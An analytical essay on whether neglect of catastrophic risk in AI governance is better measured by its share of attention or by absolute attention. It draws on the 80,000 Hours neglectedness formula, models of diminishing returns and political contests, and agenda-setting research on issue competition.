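# Share of Attention or Absolute Attention: How to Measure Neglect of Catastrophic Risk in AI Governance

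## What neglectedness means and how the two measures can disagree

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, together with the work of shaping them. It covers privacy, discrimination, deepfakes, jobs and much else, including catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a comparable disaster. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against human aims and people cannot correct or stop them. People who work on catastrophic risk often call it neglected, usually meaning that one more person or dollar would do an unusual amount of good there. Two ways to check are to measure its share of the attention within AI governance and to measure the absolute amount of attention it gets, and these can give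 opposite answers.

The share measure is attention to catastrophic risk divided by all AI policy attention of the same kind. The absolute measure is the amount of attention to catastrophic risk, regardless of what the rest of the field does. In an invented example, an AI policy field grows from 1,000 people to 10,000, and the number working on catastrophic risk grows from 100 to 500. Their share falls from 10% to 5%, so by the share measure the work is twice as neglected as before. Their number rises fivefold, so by the absolute measure it is a fifth as neglected. The two results differ by a factor of ten because the whole field grew tenfold, and faster growth would have widened the gap.

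The two measures can also disagree when the field shrinks. If the number of people working on AI governance fell from 10,000 to 4,000, and the number working on catastrophic risk fell from 500 to 400, the share working on catastrophic risk would double from 5% to 10% even though their number had fallen by a fifth.

Besides staff, researchers count money, documents, speeches and laws. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers 147 AI-related laws that the US Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents, some enacted and some only proposed, and calculates the share that mentions each of 24 AI risks. An hour that a civil servant spends on deepfakes is not spent on loss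 of control, so one risk's share of staff time can rise only if another's falls. But a document can mention ten risks, so every risk's share of documents can rise at once.

### The formula

The idea of neglectedness that most people in this debate have in mind comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, devised a framework for comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, later made it quantitative. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity a job-seeker or donor cares about, the good done per extra person or dollar, and splits it into three factors:

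- Scale (importance): good done / % of the problem solved
- Solvability (tractability): % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness: % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar. "% of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, and "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between solvability and neglectedness.

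Suppose that, in the invented field, removing one percentage point of catastrophic risk does 10 units of good, and each 1% increase in staff removes 0.1 of a percentage point. When 100 people work on the problem, one more is a 1% increase, so that person does 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 unit of good. Once 500 people work on it, one more is a 0.2% increase, so that person does 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 units, a fifth as much.

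The result of this calculation is the same whether the 500 work among 1,000 colleagues or 10,000. That is a strong point in favor of the absolute measure, but the calculation holds solvability and scale fixed. Holding solvability fixed amounts to assuming that returns diminish in a particular way. Scale could also change. If AI grew more capable in the meantime and the danger became five times as large, the new recruit would be back to 1 unit.

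The other 9,500 people can still affect how valuable an extra catastrophic-risk specialist is. 80,000 Hours counts only "direct effort" under neglectedness, meaning the work of people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. It accounts for help from work aimed at other problems under solvability, because if others are already making much of the progress indirectly, a large increase in direct effort will speed things up less. Its example is ageing, where general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress and research aimed at ageing itself comparatively little. So if people who write cybersecurity rules or incident-reporting laws also reduce catastrophic risk somewhat, hiring more of them makes an extra catastrophic-risk specialist somewhat less valuable. Under the share measure, however, every person hired elsewhere in AI policy makes catastrophic risk look more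 neglected, because its share falls.

### Four things people mean by "neglected"

People use "neglectedness" in more senses than the one in the formula. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) lists three, and there is another in everyday usage.

In one sense, a problem is neglected if promising work on it is going undone and new resources would let somebody do it. Oesterheld points out that this sense obviously matters because it is quite close to a calculation of expected value. Neither headcounts nor shares measure it directly, since a field of 500 people could be missing an excellent project for lack of one lawyer, and a field of five could have nothing useful to do. Finding out requires looking at the projects themselves. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, contains some evidence of this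 kind. Senior people often told its author that someone was already "covering" a given institution, but sometimes that turned out to mean that one person had given one talk there in 2023. To the author's knowledge, CeSIA was the first organization to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. The author acknowledges running an organization that does exactly this work and says readers should discount the post accordingly, though others could at least check its claims about who has briefed whom.

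Neglectedness can also mean that you care about a problem much more than society does. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that if you care about an outcome K times more than society does, you should expect work on it to be about K times as effective as other work, judged by your own values. The argument is that society spreads its resources until the last dollar buys equal value everywhere, as society sees value. Suppose that at this point a given sum buys either a basket of ordinary goods or ten units of the outcome you care about. Society values the two equally. If you care about the outcome ten times as much, you value one unit as much as the basket, so spending the sum on the outcome gets you ten times the value. The note extends this argument to politicians who invest attention and political capital. It also limits the claim to opportunities that society almost takes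 up, since a project that nobody would consider may be bad.

The share measure is useful here because the way a field divides its people is a clue to how it weighs its problems. If catastrophic risk and the rest of AI policy matter equally in the invented field, and returns are logarithmic in both, the value of one more person is proportional to importance divided by headcount. At the start, with 100 people on catastrophic risk and 900 on everything else, an extra person was worth nine times as much on catastrophic risk. Later, with 500 and 9,500, an extra person was worth nineteen times as much there. The share measure therefore suits someone already working in AI policy, who has more reason to move to catastrophic risk than before, even though each new arrival there does only a fifth as much good. Someone choosing between AI and, say, pandemic preparedness should use the absolute measure,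 because they have less reason to come to catastrophic risk if nothing has changed in pandemic preparedness.

*Everything is neglected*, a 2026 post about charitable giving, reaches a similar view. Any area looks underfunded next to one that gets more money (Americans spend $15 billion a year on ice cream, for example), so the post recommends that donors compare only the options they are choosing between.

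In the plainest sense, a problem is neglected if few resources go to it now. EA Forum's *Neglectedness*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the word this way, and the absolute measure fits that definition directly. 80,000 Hours' current guide, *How to make a difference*, calls the resources already devoted to a problem "the most objective measure" of its neglect. It says that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder. Oesterheld accepts that resources are easier to count than undone work, and expects most people to count them for that reason. But in Oesterheld's view, how many people work on a problem, and how much more you care about it than others do, matter only as proxies for whether promising work is left. What these proxies imply about the remaining work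 depends on how quickly returns diminish, which differs from problem to problem.

In common usage, "neglected" has a fourth meaning, that a problem gets less attention than it deserves. 80,000 Hours' *Starter Guide* (2022) uses this meaning when it says that the attention paid to different issues can differ by a factor of hundreds after accounting for their size and solvability. A reply in the 2022 forum thread *Is AI safety still neglected* argues that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk, and returns are logarithmic, it should get ten times the resources. Under this definition, a problem can be neglected even if a great many people work on it.

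Either measure can serve this meaning, but someone has to decide how much attention the problem deserves. In the invented case, that benchmark determines whether the shortfall grew or shrank. If catastrophic risk should have 20% of the field, it fell from half of what it should have to a quarter. If it needs 1,000 people, it rose from a tenth of what it needs to half.

Hung and colleagues used expert ratings as a benchmark for document coverage, and the results are awkward to interpret. They took ratings from 272 experts of how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents about that risk that also mention the sector. A sector rated 3 becomes 0.5, and if it appears in 20% of the documents, the gap is 0.3. Almost no sector will appear in every document, so the method itself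 makes most gaps positive. They therefore treat the scores as a ranking of sectors and warn that vulnerability ratings and document shares are different kinds of quantity. They also caution that thin coverage in AI-specific documents does not prove inadequate governance, since general laws may already apply.

### The positions

Advocates often argue that a low share of attention shows neglect. The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* criticizes a 273-page congressional report on AI for using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. The CeSIA post makes a similar argument about the United Nations. Its author's team collected the 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found that almost none discussed risks to human survival. Both observations show something about what officials hear. They are weaker evidence about the value of having another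 person work on the problem, because a word count in one report does not measure how many people in Congress are already working on it, and a report can discuss a danger under another name.

Others measure neglectedness by absolute resources. 80,000 Hours takes this position, and it is the natural reading of its formula. The CeSIA post also argues this way. It estimates that all of AI safety governance has roughly 500 people in 45 non-technical organizations, and compares this with a single climate coalition that has more than 2,500 member organizations. An advocate can reasonably argue from both share and absolute resources while they support the same conclusion. If the 500 people became 5,000 and UN submissions still hardly mentioned catastrophe, the advocate would have to choose between the two measures.

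A third group thinks that neither share nor headcount is much of a guide. *Against neglectedness* objects that the middle terms of the formula cancel out and so add nothing to the result, and that diminishing returns should be checked case by case. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that even where returns do diminish, the more neglected cause doesn't necessarily offer the better return. In an April 2026 essay, Feng adds that money and skilled people can be scarce separately, so a well-funded field may still badly need researchers.

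The last position is about what should count as attention. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 kinds of AI risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average was 0.64, and only 2% of the scores were 3s. On this view, mentioning a risk is barely governance unless the mention has legal force, meaning a duty to obey and a public body that can punish breaches. Lack of expertise raises a similar doubt. The head of CeSIA describes governments in which the people in charge of AI do not know what a jailbreak is (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), and it is fair to ask how much their attention should count.

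Such a filter can overturn the conclusion drawn from either measure. Suppose that only 50 of the original 100 people in the invented field could draft or enforce a binding rule, and only 50 of the later 500 could. The filtered count would show no growth, whereas the unfiltered count grew fivefold. If the same filter cut the other 9,500 people to 450, catastrophic risk would hold 10% of the remaining total, twice its unfiltered share.

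## What theory says about the value of one more person or dollar

In the 80,000 Hours formula, the recruit who joined 500 colleagues did a fifth as much good as the one who joined 100. That result came from holding solvability fixed, so that each 1% increase in staff removed the same amount of risk whatever the size of the field. Only a logarithmic curve has that property. If R people work on catastrophic risk, the total good they do is

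value = k·ln(R)

where k is a constant that reflects how important and how solvable the problem is. The marginal return is the slope of this curve:

marginal return = k/R

The next person adds k/100 to a field of 100 people and k/500 to a field of 500. Every doubling of staff adds the same value, about 0.69k, but it takes 100 recruits in the first field and 500 in the second. The formula leaves out the rest of AI policy. The absolute measure is therefore right if returns are logarithmic and other AI policy work neither helps nor hinders work on catastrophic risk, though either condition can fail.

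### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series of essays on this for the Global Priorities Project, begins with a single problem that pays off all at once. Work on it achieves nothing until people have put in some amount D, and then it achieves everything. If they knew D, returns would look like a cliff. But for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or changing a political system through lobbying, people often don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's approximation treats each order of magnitude as equally likely, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance that z units of work are enough is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), and the chance that the next unit solves the problem is

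1/(z·ln(y/x))

This has the same form as k/R. For example, a hypothetical treaty on dangerous AI might need anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years of work. After 100 person-years, the next person-year has about a 0.11% chance of completing it. After 500, the chance is about 0.02%.

These are the odds as estimated before any work begins. If 500 person-years of work haven't secured the treaty, the easier possibilities are ruled out and each remaining one becomes more likely. With this correction, Cotton-Barratt's formula is 1/(z·(ln(y) − ln(z))). It gives about 0.14% after 100 person-years and 0.04% after 500, so the return after 500 is 26% of the return after 100, instead of the uncorrected 20%.

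The z in these formulas is all the work done so far, whereas a headcount covers only the people working now. A field that has had 100 people for five years has done 500 person-years of work. If it then jumps to 500 people, its accumulated work takes a year to double, so the marginal return halves over that year instead of dropping to a fifth on the first day. A headcount can therefore exaggerate how quickly a growing field becomes crowded. But a headcount is the better guide where past work loses its value, as when a minister who got a good briefing leaves office, or where people are competing for the same officials' time.

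Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the argument to fields that contain many problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. It assumes that the difficulty of the problems varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single success is worth far more than the rest. For example, suppose ten policy changes take about 1 person-year each, ten take about 10 and ten take about 100. People who start with the easiest will spend about 10 person-years on the first batch, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, and each batch will do about the same amount of good. Each tenfold increase in work therefore adds about the same benefit, so the total benefit again grows logarithmically.

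Real people don't choose projects this neatly, but returns stay close to logarithmic under somewhat less tidy assumptions. Choosing projects by their ratio of benefit to cost also gives roughly logarithmic returns over a central range. If people know nothing and work on everything in parallel, returns fall a little more slowly. Cotton-Barratt modeled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Raising total work from 200 units to 1,000 cut the marginal return to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt is inclined to ignore the difference, because it comes from running out of problems, and most fields find new questions as they grow.

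In *Part 4* of the series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites data on drug approvals, historical progress in research, and experience curves, which track how an industry's costs fall as it produces more. None of this evidence comes from lobbying or lawmaking, so for AI governance the case is mostly theoretical. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI governance is still young. It also breaks down when people know that a problem needs at least a certain amount of work. If the treaty needs 1,000 person-years of routine drafting and negotiation on top of the uncertain part, nobody will finish it with the first few hundred.

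### The size of the problem

The simple logarithm also behaves badly when few people work on a problem. As R approaches zero, k/R goes to infinity, which would make the first person to work on anything infinitely valuable. A common repair is to add a constant S for the size of the problem:

value = B·ln(1 + R/S)

marginal return = B/(S + R)

B sets how much good there is to do, and S sets how many people can join before the good opportunities run low. The first person adds about B/S, and once S people are at work, the next one adds half that. How much crowding matters today depends on the ratio of the current headcount to S.

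| Size of the problem (S) | Marginal return with 500 people, as % of the return with 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

If S is 10,000, growth from 100 people to 500 lowers the marginal return by only about 4%. By the absolute measure, the field is nonetheless a fifth as neglected as before, and the neglectedness factor in the 80,000 Hours formula also falls to a fifth. But solvability rises 4.8-fold, because a 1% increase in staff is now five people instead of one, and each is nearly as useful as before.

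Oesterheld distrusts resources as a proxy because curves of diminishing returns can differ in scale as well as in shape. *Against neglectedness* argues that large problems should have gentler curves because they contain more sub-problems at every level of difficulty, so the easy ones take longer to use up. Its example is that building a robust system of global governance involves orders of magnitude more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so returns should diminish far more slowly.

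Governing AI looks more like global governance than like schistosomiasis, which suggests a large S, but a headcount doesn't give its value. Estimating S would require asking how many more people could start tomorrow on projects about as good as the current ones. CeSIA found that some international bodies had never had a presentation on loss of control, which suggests there is room for more work. However, those bodies may be willing to hear from only a few people.

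With B fixed, a larger S lowers the first person's return, because the same total good takes more work. If B and S grow in proportion, the first person's return stays about the same and later people's returns rise. When both are 1,000, the first person adds about 1 unit and the 501st adds about 0.67. When both are 10,000, the 501st adds about 0.95.

Returns may not be logarithmic. *Against neglectedness* suggests fitting a power curve to a field's own history. The next person's contribution to a field of R people is then (R + 1)^D − R^D, where a higher D means that returns diminish more slowly. If D is 0.5, fivefold growth cuts the marginal return to 45% of what it was, and if D is 1, the marginal return stays the same. The essay concedes that D is hard to estimate. To estimate it for AI governance, people would first have to agree on what counts as progress.

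### When other AI policy work helps

So far the other 9,500 people in the invented field have had no effect on catastrophic risk. Some of them surely do, for example by writing cybersecurity rules that make it harder to steal a dangerous model. Let c be the number of catastrophic-risk specialists, o the number of other people in AI policy, and t the spillover, meaning the fraction of a specialist's work that each of the others does in passing. The effective workforce is c + t·o, and with logarithmic returns

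marginal return of a specialist = k/(c + t·o)

With 500 specialists, 9,500 others and a spillover of 0.05, the effective workforce is 500 + 475 = 975. If the others double to 19,000, it rises to 500 + 950 = 1,450. The specialists' share of the field falls from 5% to about 2.6%, which makes their work almost twice as neglected by the share measure, but the return to adding one more specialist falls by about a third.

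Spillover makes the absolute measure too optimistic as well. When the invented field grew from 100 specialists and 900 others to 500 and 9,500, the effective workforce grew from 145 to 975, so the marginal return fell to 15% of its old level, not 20%. Anyone who counts only specialists and credits them with all of the problem's importance is assuming that t is zero.

The value of t is a judgement call, and small changes in it matter when the other group is large. Doubling that group would have lowered a specialist's return by only 14% if t were 0.01, but by 44% if t were 0.2. Even at 0.2, one more specialist would do five times as much about catastrophic risk as one more person elsewhere in AI policy.

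Other work can also have the opposite effect and make specialists more productive. Economists call such inputs complementary, and money and skilled people are another example. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications*, an EA Forum post, compares two causes in which output is 100 times the square root of capital times labor. Malaria nets have 100 units of capital and 10 of labor, while carbon reduction has 30 of each. Malaria has more resources in total, so it is less neglected by a simple count. Yet one more unit of labor adds about 158 to the output on malaria and 50 on carbon, because malaria has plenty of money and few people to use it. One more unit of capital adds about 16 on malaria and 50 on carbon, so in this example a job-seeker would do more good by choosing malaria and a donor would do more good by choosing carbon.

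80,000 Hours suggested the same square-root formula in its comments on *Against neglectedness*, for cases where another person becomes more valuable because money has flowed in but talent hasn't. The formula could fit AI governance if the rest of the field builds things that specialists need. A proposal to make companies test their models for dangerous abilities is worth more in a country that already has an AI regulator with inspectors and a budget, even if that regulator was set up to deal with discrimination. If the value of the specialists' work is proportional to the square root of the product of c and o, doubling the rest of the field raises the return to one more specialist by 41%.

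### Rivals and opponents

The rest of AI policy can also get in the way. Economists usually model this kind of rivalry with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 for court trials and other two-sided conflicts:

success = c/(c + o)

Here c is the effort of one side, o is the effort of the other, and success is the first side's probability of winning. Each unit of effort is like one ticket in a lottery. *The theory of contests* (Corchón) applies the formula to two parties that buy advertising to win an election. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the formula belongs to a family that follows from three conditions. A contestant's chance of winning must rise with their own effort and fall with anyone else's. The odds between two contestants must not depend on a third. If everyone multiplies their effort by the same factor, nobody's chances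 must change.

In this formula, the share measure is exactly the probability of success, which is probably why a small share feels so alarming to people in a political fight. The value of another person is a different quantity, the slope:

marginal return = o/(c + o)²

With 10 people against 90, the smaller side wins 10% of the time, and the marginal return is 90/100² = 0.009, so one more person adds about 0.9 percentage points to its chance of winning. If the opponents grow to 190, the smaller side wins 5% of the time and the marginal return is 190/200² = 0.00475. The share has halved, so by the share measure the work is twice as neglected, but each recruit now achieves about half as much because they join a contest of 200 people instead of 100.

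If s is the smaller side's share and c is its number of people, the slope is s(1 − s)/c, so the value of one more person depends on both the share and the absolute number. For a given c, the return is highest when the sides are equal, and it falls as the share drops below one half. If 10 people face 10 opponents, one more adds about 2.5 percentage points to their chance of success. With 100 people against 900, the chance is the same 10% as with 10 against 90, but each recruit adds a tenth as much.

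Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this effect suppression, meaning that extra effort by the leading side lowers the trailing side's marginal return. They show that it holds throughout Tullock's family of formulas whatever the parameters, so anyone who uses the formula is assuming suppression. Their own formula has a parameter a that can be positive or negative. Each extra unit of effort by the leading side changes the trailing side's marginal return by −2a times the gap between them. When a is negative, the leader's effort raises the trailing side's marginal return, which they call empowerment.

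In the paper's example, two politicians spend money to influence voters, media outlets and donors. If the outlets and donors want favors from whoever wins, they support the candidate who seems to be ahead, and the other candidate's spending buys less influence. If the outlets care more about their audience, a lopsided race makes contrast and scrutiny more valuable to them, and the underdog's spending buys more influence. Something similar could happen when AI companies spend heavily against a safety bill. The spending might persuade legislators that the bill will fail, or it might attract news coverage that gets the bill's few advocates onto television. The model is static and represents a whole political system with one parameter, so we can't use it to tell which outcome is more likely.

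How effort turns into influence also matters. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) derives Tullock's formula for lobbying from a model in which a government and an interest group each produce evidence and an unbiased decision-maker compares it. If evidence grew in direct proportion to effort, the formula would instead be exponential, and the odds would depend on the difference in effort rather than the ratio. A side's share of the effort would then not measure its chance of winning, because 100 people against 900 would be in a far worse position than 10 against 90, though both have a 10% share.

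Not everyone else in AI policy belongs in the o of a contest. Someone who works on deepfakes isn't trying to defeat rules on catastrophic risk, though they may want the same slot on a committee's agenda as a catastrophic-risk specialist. If the two groups split n hearings in proportion to their numbers, the marginal return to a specialist is n·o/(c + o)². With n fixed, this behaves just like a contest with opponents. But a growing field may also persuade legislators to hold more hearings on AI. If the number of others and the number of hearings both double, the return to one more specialist rises slightly.

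The table below compares these cases. In each, the number of specialists stays at 500 while the rest of the field doubles from 9,500 to 19,000, so the specialists' share falls from 5% to 2.6%.

| What the other people's work does | Value of the specialists' work | Change in the return to one more specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect on catastrophic risk | k·ln(c) | None |
| Does a little of the same job (t = 0.05) | k·ln(c + t·o) | −33% |
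| Makes specialists more effective | k·√(c·o) | +41% |
| Competes for a fixed number of hearings | n·c/(c + o) | −47% |
| Competes for hearings that double in number | n·c/(c + o) | +5% |
| Opposes the specialists outright | c/(c + o) | −47% |

The share measure shows the work becoming nearly twice as neglected in every row. The return does not come close to doubling in any row, and in half of them it falls by a third or more. The absolute measure shows no change, which is right in the first row and nearly right in the fifth. Real AI policy is a mixture of all these relations, and people who disagree about the two measures may actually disagree about how much of each relation is in the mixture.

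Counts of resources usually ignore the difference between help and opposition. *Against neglectedness* points out that some climate activists campaign for nuclear power while others campaign against it. If their efforts cancelled out, the usual count would still include both, making climate change look less neglected. A headcount of everyone who works on AI catastrophe would have the same flaw if it included people paid to argue that the risk is imaginary.

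### Set-up costs and increasing returns

In all these formulas, each new specialist is worth less than the last if everything else stays the same. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, argues that this can be wrong for the first people to work on a problem. Šimčikas had studied animal welfare problems that almost nobody works on, such as baitfish and the rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first saw the lack of attention purely as an advantage. But the first people to take up such a problem have to build up knowledge from scratch, start an organization in which everyone is a beginner, and find funders for something funders have never heard of, whereas someone expanding suicide hotlines can hire people who already know how to run them.

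Šimčikas calls this only a minor argument against new causes, because finding out whether one is promising has value of its own. A reply on the forum adds that set-up costs make the answer depend on how much you can invest. Suppose the first five people in a field achieve nothing, and value then grows as k·ln(R/5), where R is the number of people in the field. One person entering an empty field adds nothing. Ten people entering together add about 0.69k, but they would add only about 0.095k to a field that already had 100. A donor who can pay for a team of ten should therefore prefer the empty field, where the team adds about seven times as much value, while a lone job-seeker should stay out of it.

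AI governance as a whole is past this stage, if CeSIA's estimate of roughly 500 people is anywhere near right. Set-up costs may still matter in a country or an international body where nobody has raised catastrophic risk before. Newcomers there can borrow arguments and draft laws from elsewhere, but not all methods carry over. When a commenter suggested that the skills of existing animal charities would transfer to baitfish, Šimčikas agreed about outreach to legislators but thought campaigns against companies wouldn't work, because the baitfish trade has no public-facing brands with customers who care.

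Feng goes further, arguing that returns in most real areas follow an S-shaped curve, rising before they fall. A safety standard gets more useful as more places adopt it, and a campaign for a law may achieve nothing for years before succeeding in a single vote. Feng's main example is solar power. Renewable energy, most of it solar, attracted a record $386 billion of investment in the first half of 2025, while solar still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more investment continues to cut costs and speed adoption. This is good evidence that a crowded field can still be worth entering, but weaker evidence of increasing returns, because Cotton-Barratt cites experience curves, the falling costs seen in industries like solar, in support of logarithmic returns. 80,000 Hours allows that returns may increase when a problem has very few resources, but thinks this is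 more common within single organizations than across a whole problem.

Contests give a clearer reason to expect increasing returns in politics. In the general version of Tullock's formula that He and colleagues study, each side's effort is raised to a power r, and the simple lottery is the case where r is 1. If r is 2, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers, and c people have a c²/(c² + o²) chance of beating o opponents. Against 90 opponents, the 11th person adds about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of winning, and the 21st adds about 0.46. Returns keep rising until the smaller side has about 52 people. A badly outnumbered side in such a contest does poorly partly because it is small, so it should concentrate its people on a few contests. More opponents still hurt it. If they grow from 90 to 190, the return to one more person on a side of 10 drops by more than three-quarters.

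*Against neglectedness* also argues against diminishing returns for problems that yield almost all their benefit at the end, such as eliminating an infectious disease. If the solution takes a fixed number of hours, somebody has to work all of them, and the first hour is worth as much as the last. But Cotton-Barratt's treaty-like problem is also all-or-nothing, and its returns diminish because nobody knows how many hours it will take. So this objection is strongest when people know roughly how much is needed. For example, campaigners who know that a bill is three votes short should value those votes far more than a logarithmic curve would suggest.

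### When other people have already chosen well

A low headcount might also mean that other people looked at the problem and decided against it. Under logarithmic returns, well-informed people who want to do the most good will leave crowded problems for emptier ones until k/R is the same everywhere. A problem with a k of 1,000 would then have ten times as many people as one with a k of 100, but one more person would do equal good on either, so there would be no gain from choosing the second because it had fewer people. Problems would have nobody working on them only if even the first person would achieve less there than they could elsewhere.

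Governments, companies and donors don't allocate AI policy staff this well, but they don't do it at random either, which weakens the inference that one more person is worth more where there are fewer people. If two problems look equally important and solvable to you, and one has a tenth of the people, others may be undervaluing it, in which case your work there is worth ten times as much. But they may know something you don't, in which case it may be worth no more than work on the other problem. If you think these are equally likely, the expected advantage is 5.5 to 1 rather than 10 to 1.

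The usual reply is to look for problems that are neglected for reasons unrelated to how much good the work does. The obvious reason is a difference in values, as in 80,000 Hours' argument about caring K times more than society does. Catastrophic risk is plausibly neglected for such a reason, because most of the people who would suffer from a global disaster live in other countries or have not been born, and cannot vote for the politicians who could prevent it.

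I would apply this with more caution to the share measure than to comparisons with society at large.

The other 9,500 people in the invented field know more about AI than the general public does, so their decision to work on something else is better evidence than the public's. The specialists' small share of the field is some evidence that they are wrong about where they are most useful if the others have the same values, but it is hardly evidence of anything if most of the others just took the jobs that were on offer.

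### Neglected work inside crowded fields

Even a field with plenty of people can leave its best work undone. *Against neglectedness* reports that only 4 of the 76 animal charities on Wikipedia's UK list seemed to focus on factory farming, which it considers by far the most important near-term issue in animal welfare. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes counting the resources that go to each solution instead of each problem. For instance, the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people in a nuclear winter.

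The same arithmetic applies to the 500 catastrophic-risk specialists. If their work is divided into ten equally important areas with separate logarithmic returns, and nine areas have 55 people each while the tenth has 5, one more person does eleven times as much good in the tenth area as in any of the others. Someone who knew only the total of 500 and its share of AI policy could not detect this difference.

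Counting by solution has problems too, and replies to the post show some of them. The post gives rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, but a commenter who follows climate philanthropy replies that natural solutions of that kind are among the best funded in the field. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, warns that a solution inside a crowded problem may be neglected for a good reason. This commenter was interviewing at a company that makes sensors from aptamers, a type of molecule that binds to specific targets. The company has almost no competitors among makers of aptamer sensors, but a great many among all companies that sell tests for the same things.

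Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of solution matters compared with the choice of problem. One reply is that giving cash to the world's poorest people does about 100 times as much good as extra consumption in rich countries, and that providing malaria nets does at least 1,000 times as much. On those figures, choosing whom to help multiplies the benefit by 100, and choosing the best way to help them multiplies it by about another 10. Another reply is that the best solutions change too quickly to plan a career around, while a problem can stay important for 20 years. The finer count, by solution, is therefore more useful to a donor with money to give this year than to a student choosing a degree.

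For an individual, personal fit may matter more than any of this. *Against neglectedness* argues that small numbers of people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so it makes more sense to compare pairings of a person and a cause than causes alone. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit as a separate factor, which can make up to a 100-fold difference between causes. It accepted that some of the other criticisms probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but did not think they reverse the ranking. If returns are logarithmic, fivefold growth in a field divides the value of one more recruit by five, which someone with the right skills could easily make up for.

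## Experiments and agenda studies on whether issues compete for attention

When catastrophic risk's share of AI policy falls, other AI issues may have taken attention that catastrophic risk would otherwise have received, or they may have attracted new attention. A falling share is much worse in the first case. People usually claim that crowding out runs the other way, with talk of catastrophe drawing attention away from harms AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If attention to AI were a fixed sum, both claims would be true, because one group of issues could gain attention only if the other lost it.

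### The case that attention is scarce

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource for which social problems compete in the media and other public arenas. In their model, each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Attention to a problem can also grow, since attention in one arena increases attention in others.

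*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) makes the stronger claim that agenda-setting is zero-sum, so a new issue can get onto the public agenda only at the expense of others. Zhu divides that agenda into five parts: the issues that interest groups promote, those the media cover, those the audience cares about, those each policymaker prefers, and the priorities that policymakers settle on together, which budgets measure best. All five have limited capacity. An American network newscast of the time fitted 12 to 15 stories into about 22 minutes. Cable news and newsletters added a lot of coverage, but in Zhu's view they did not enlarge the audience's agenda, because people have limited time and can process only so much information. Even when surveys let respondents name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

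Zhu also borrows Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of "surplus compassion", the concern people have left for less personal problems after dealing with their own. When the economy is in trouble, for example, people generally worry less about international problems. Concern about catastrophic risk looks vulnerable to this, since someone who fears losing their job to AI may have little concern left for a disaster that might never happen.

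To test the theory, Zhu modeled how concern about an issue changes from one week to the next:

change in concern = b·(news about the issue × concern about other issues) − c·(news about other issues × concern about the issue)

The first term is the people an issue gains from other issues because of its own coverage, and the second is the people it loses to other issues because of theirs. Zhu applied the model to the three problems that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. The data came from 16 national polls and 48 weeks of stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three network newscasts.

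The deficit and the war competed as predicted, with coverage of each reducing concern about the other. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the effects on the economy. News about the recession had no statistically significant effect on concern about the other two. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four are the insignificant ones, so the evidence for a general zero-sum rule is weaker than that count implies. Zhu also acknowledges that the three issues made up only 40% of poll answers and that national totals can't show whether individuals switched from one worry to another.

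A much longer test gives the theory more support. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) used Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. It found that issues mostly compete, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over those six decades. Cooperation was more likely between issues that involve "postmaterialist" values, such as self-expression, than between issues of income or security. But the poll question probably produces some of the competition, because a person who starts to name AI has to stop naming another issue, even if they are still just as worried about that issue.

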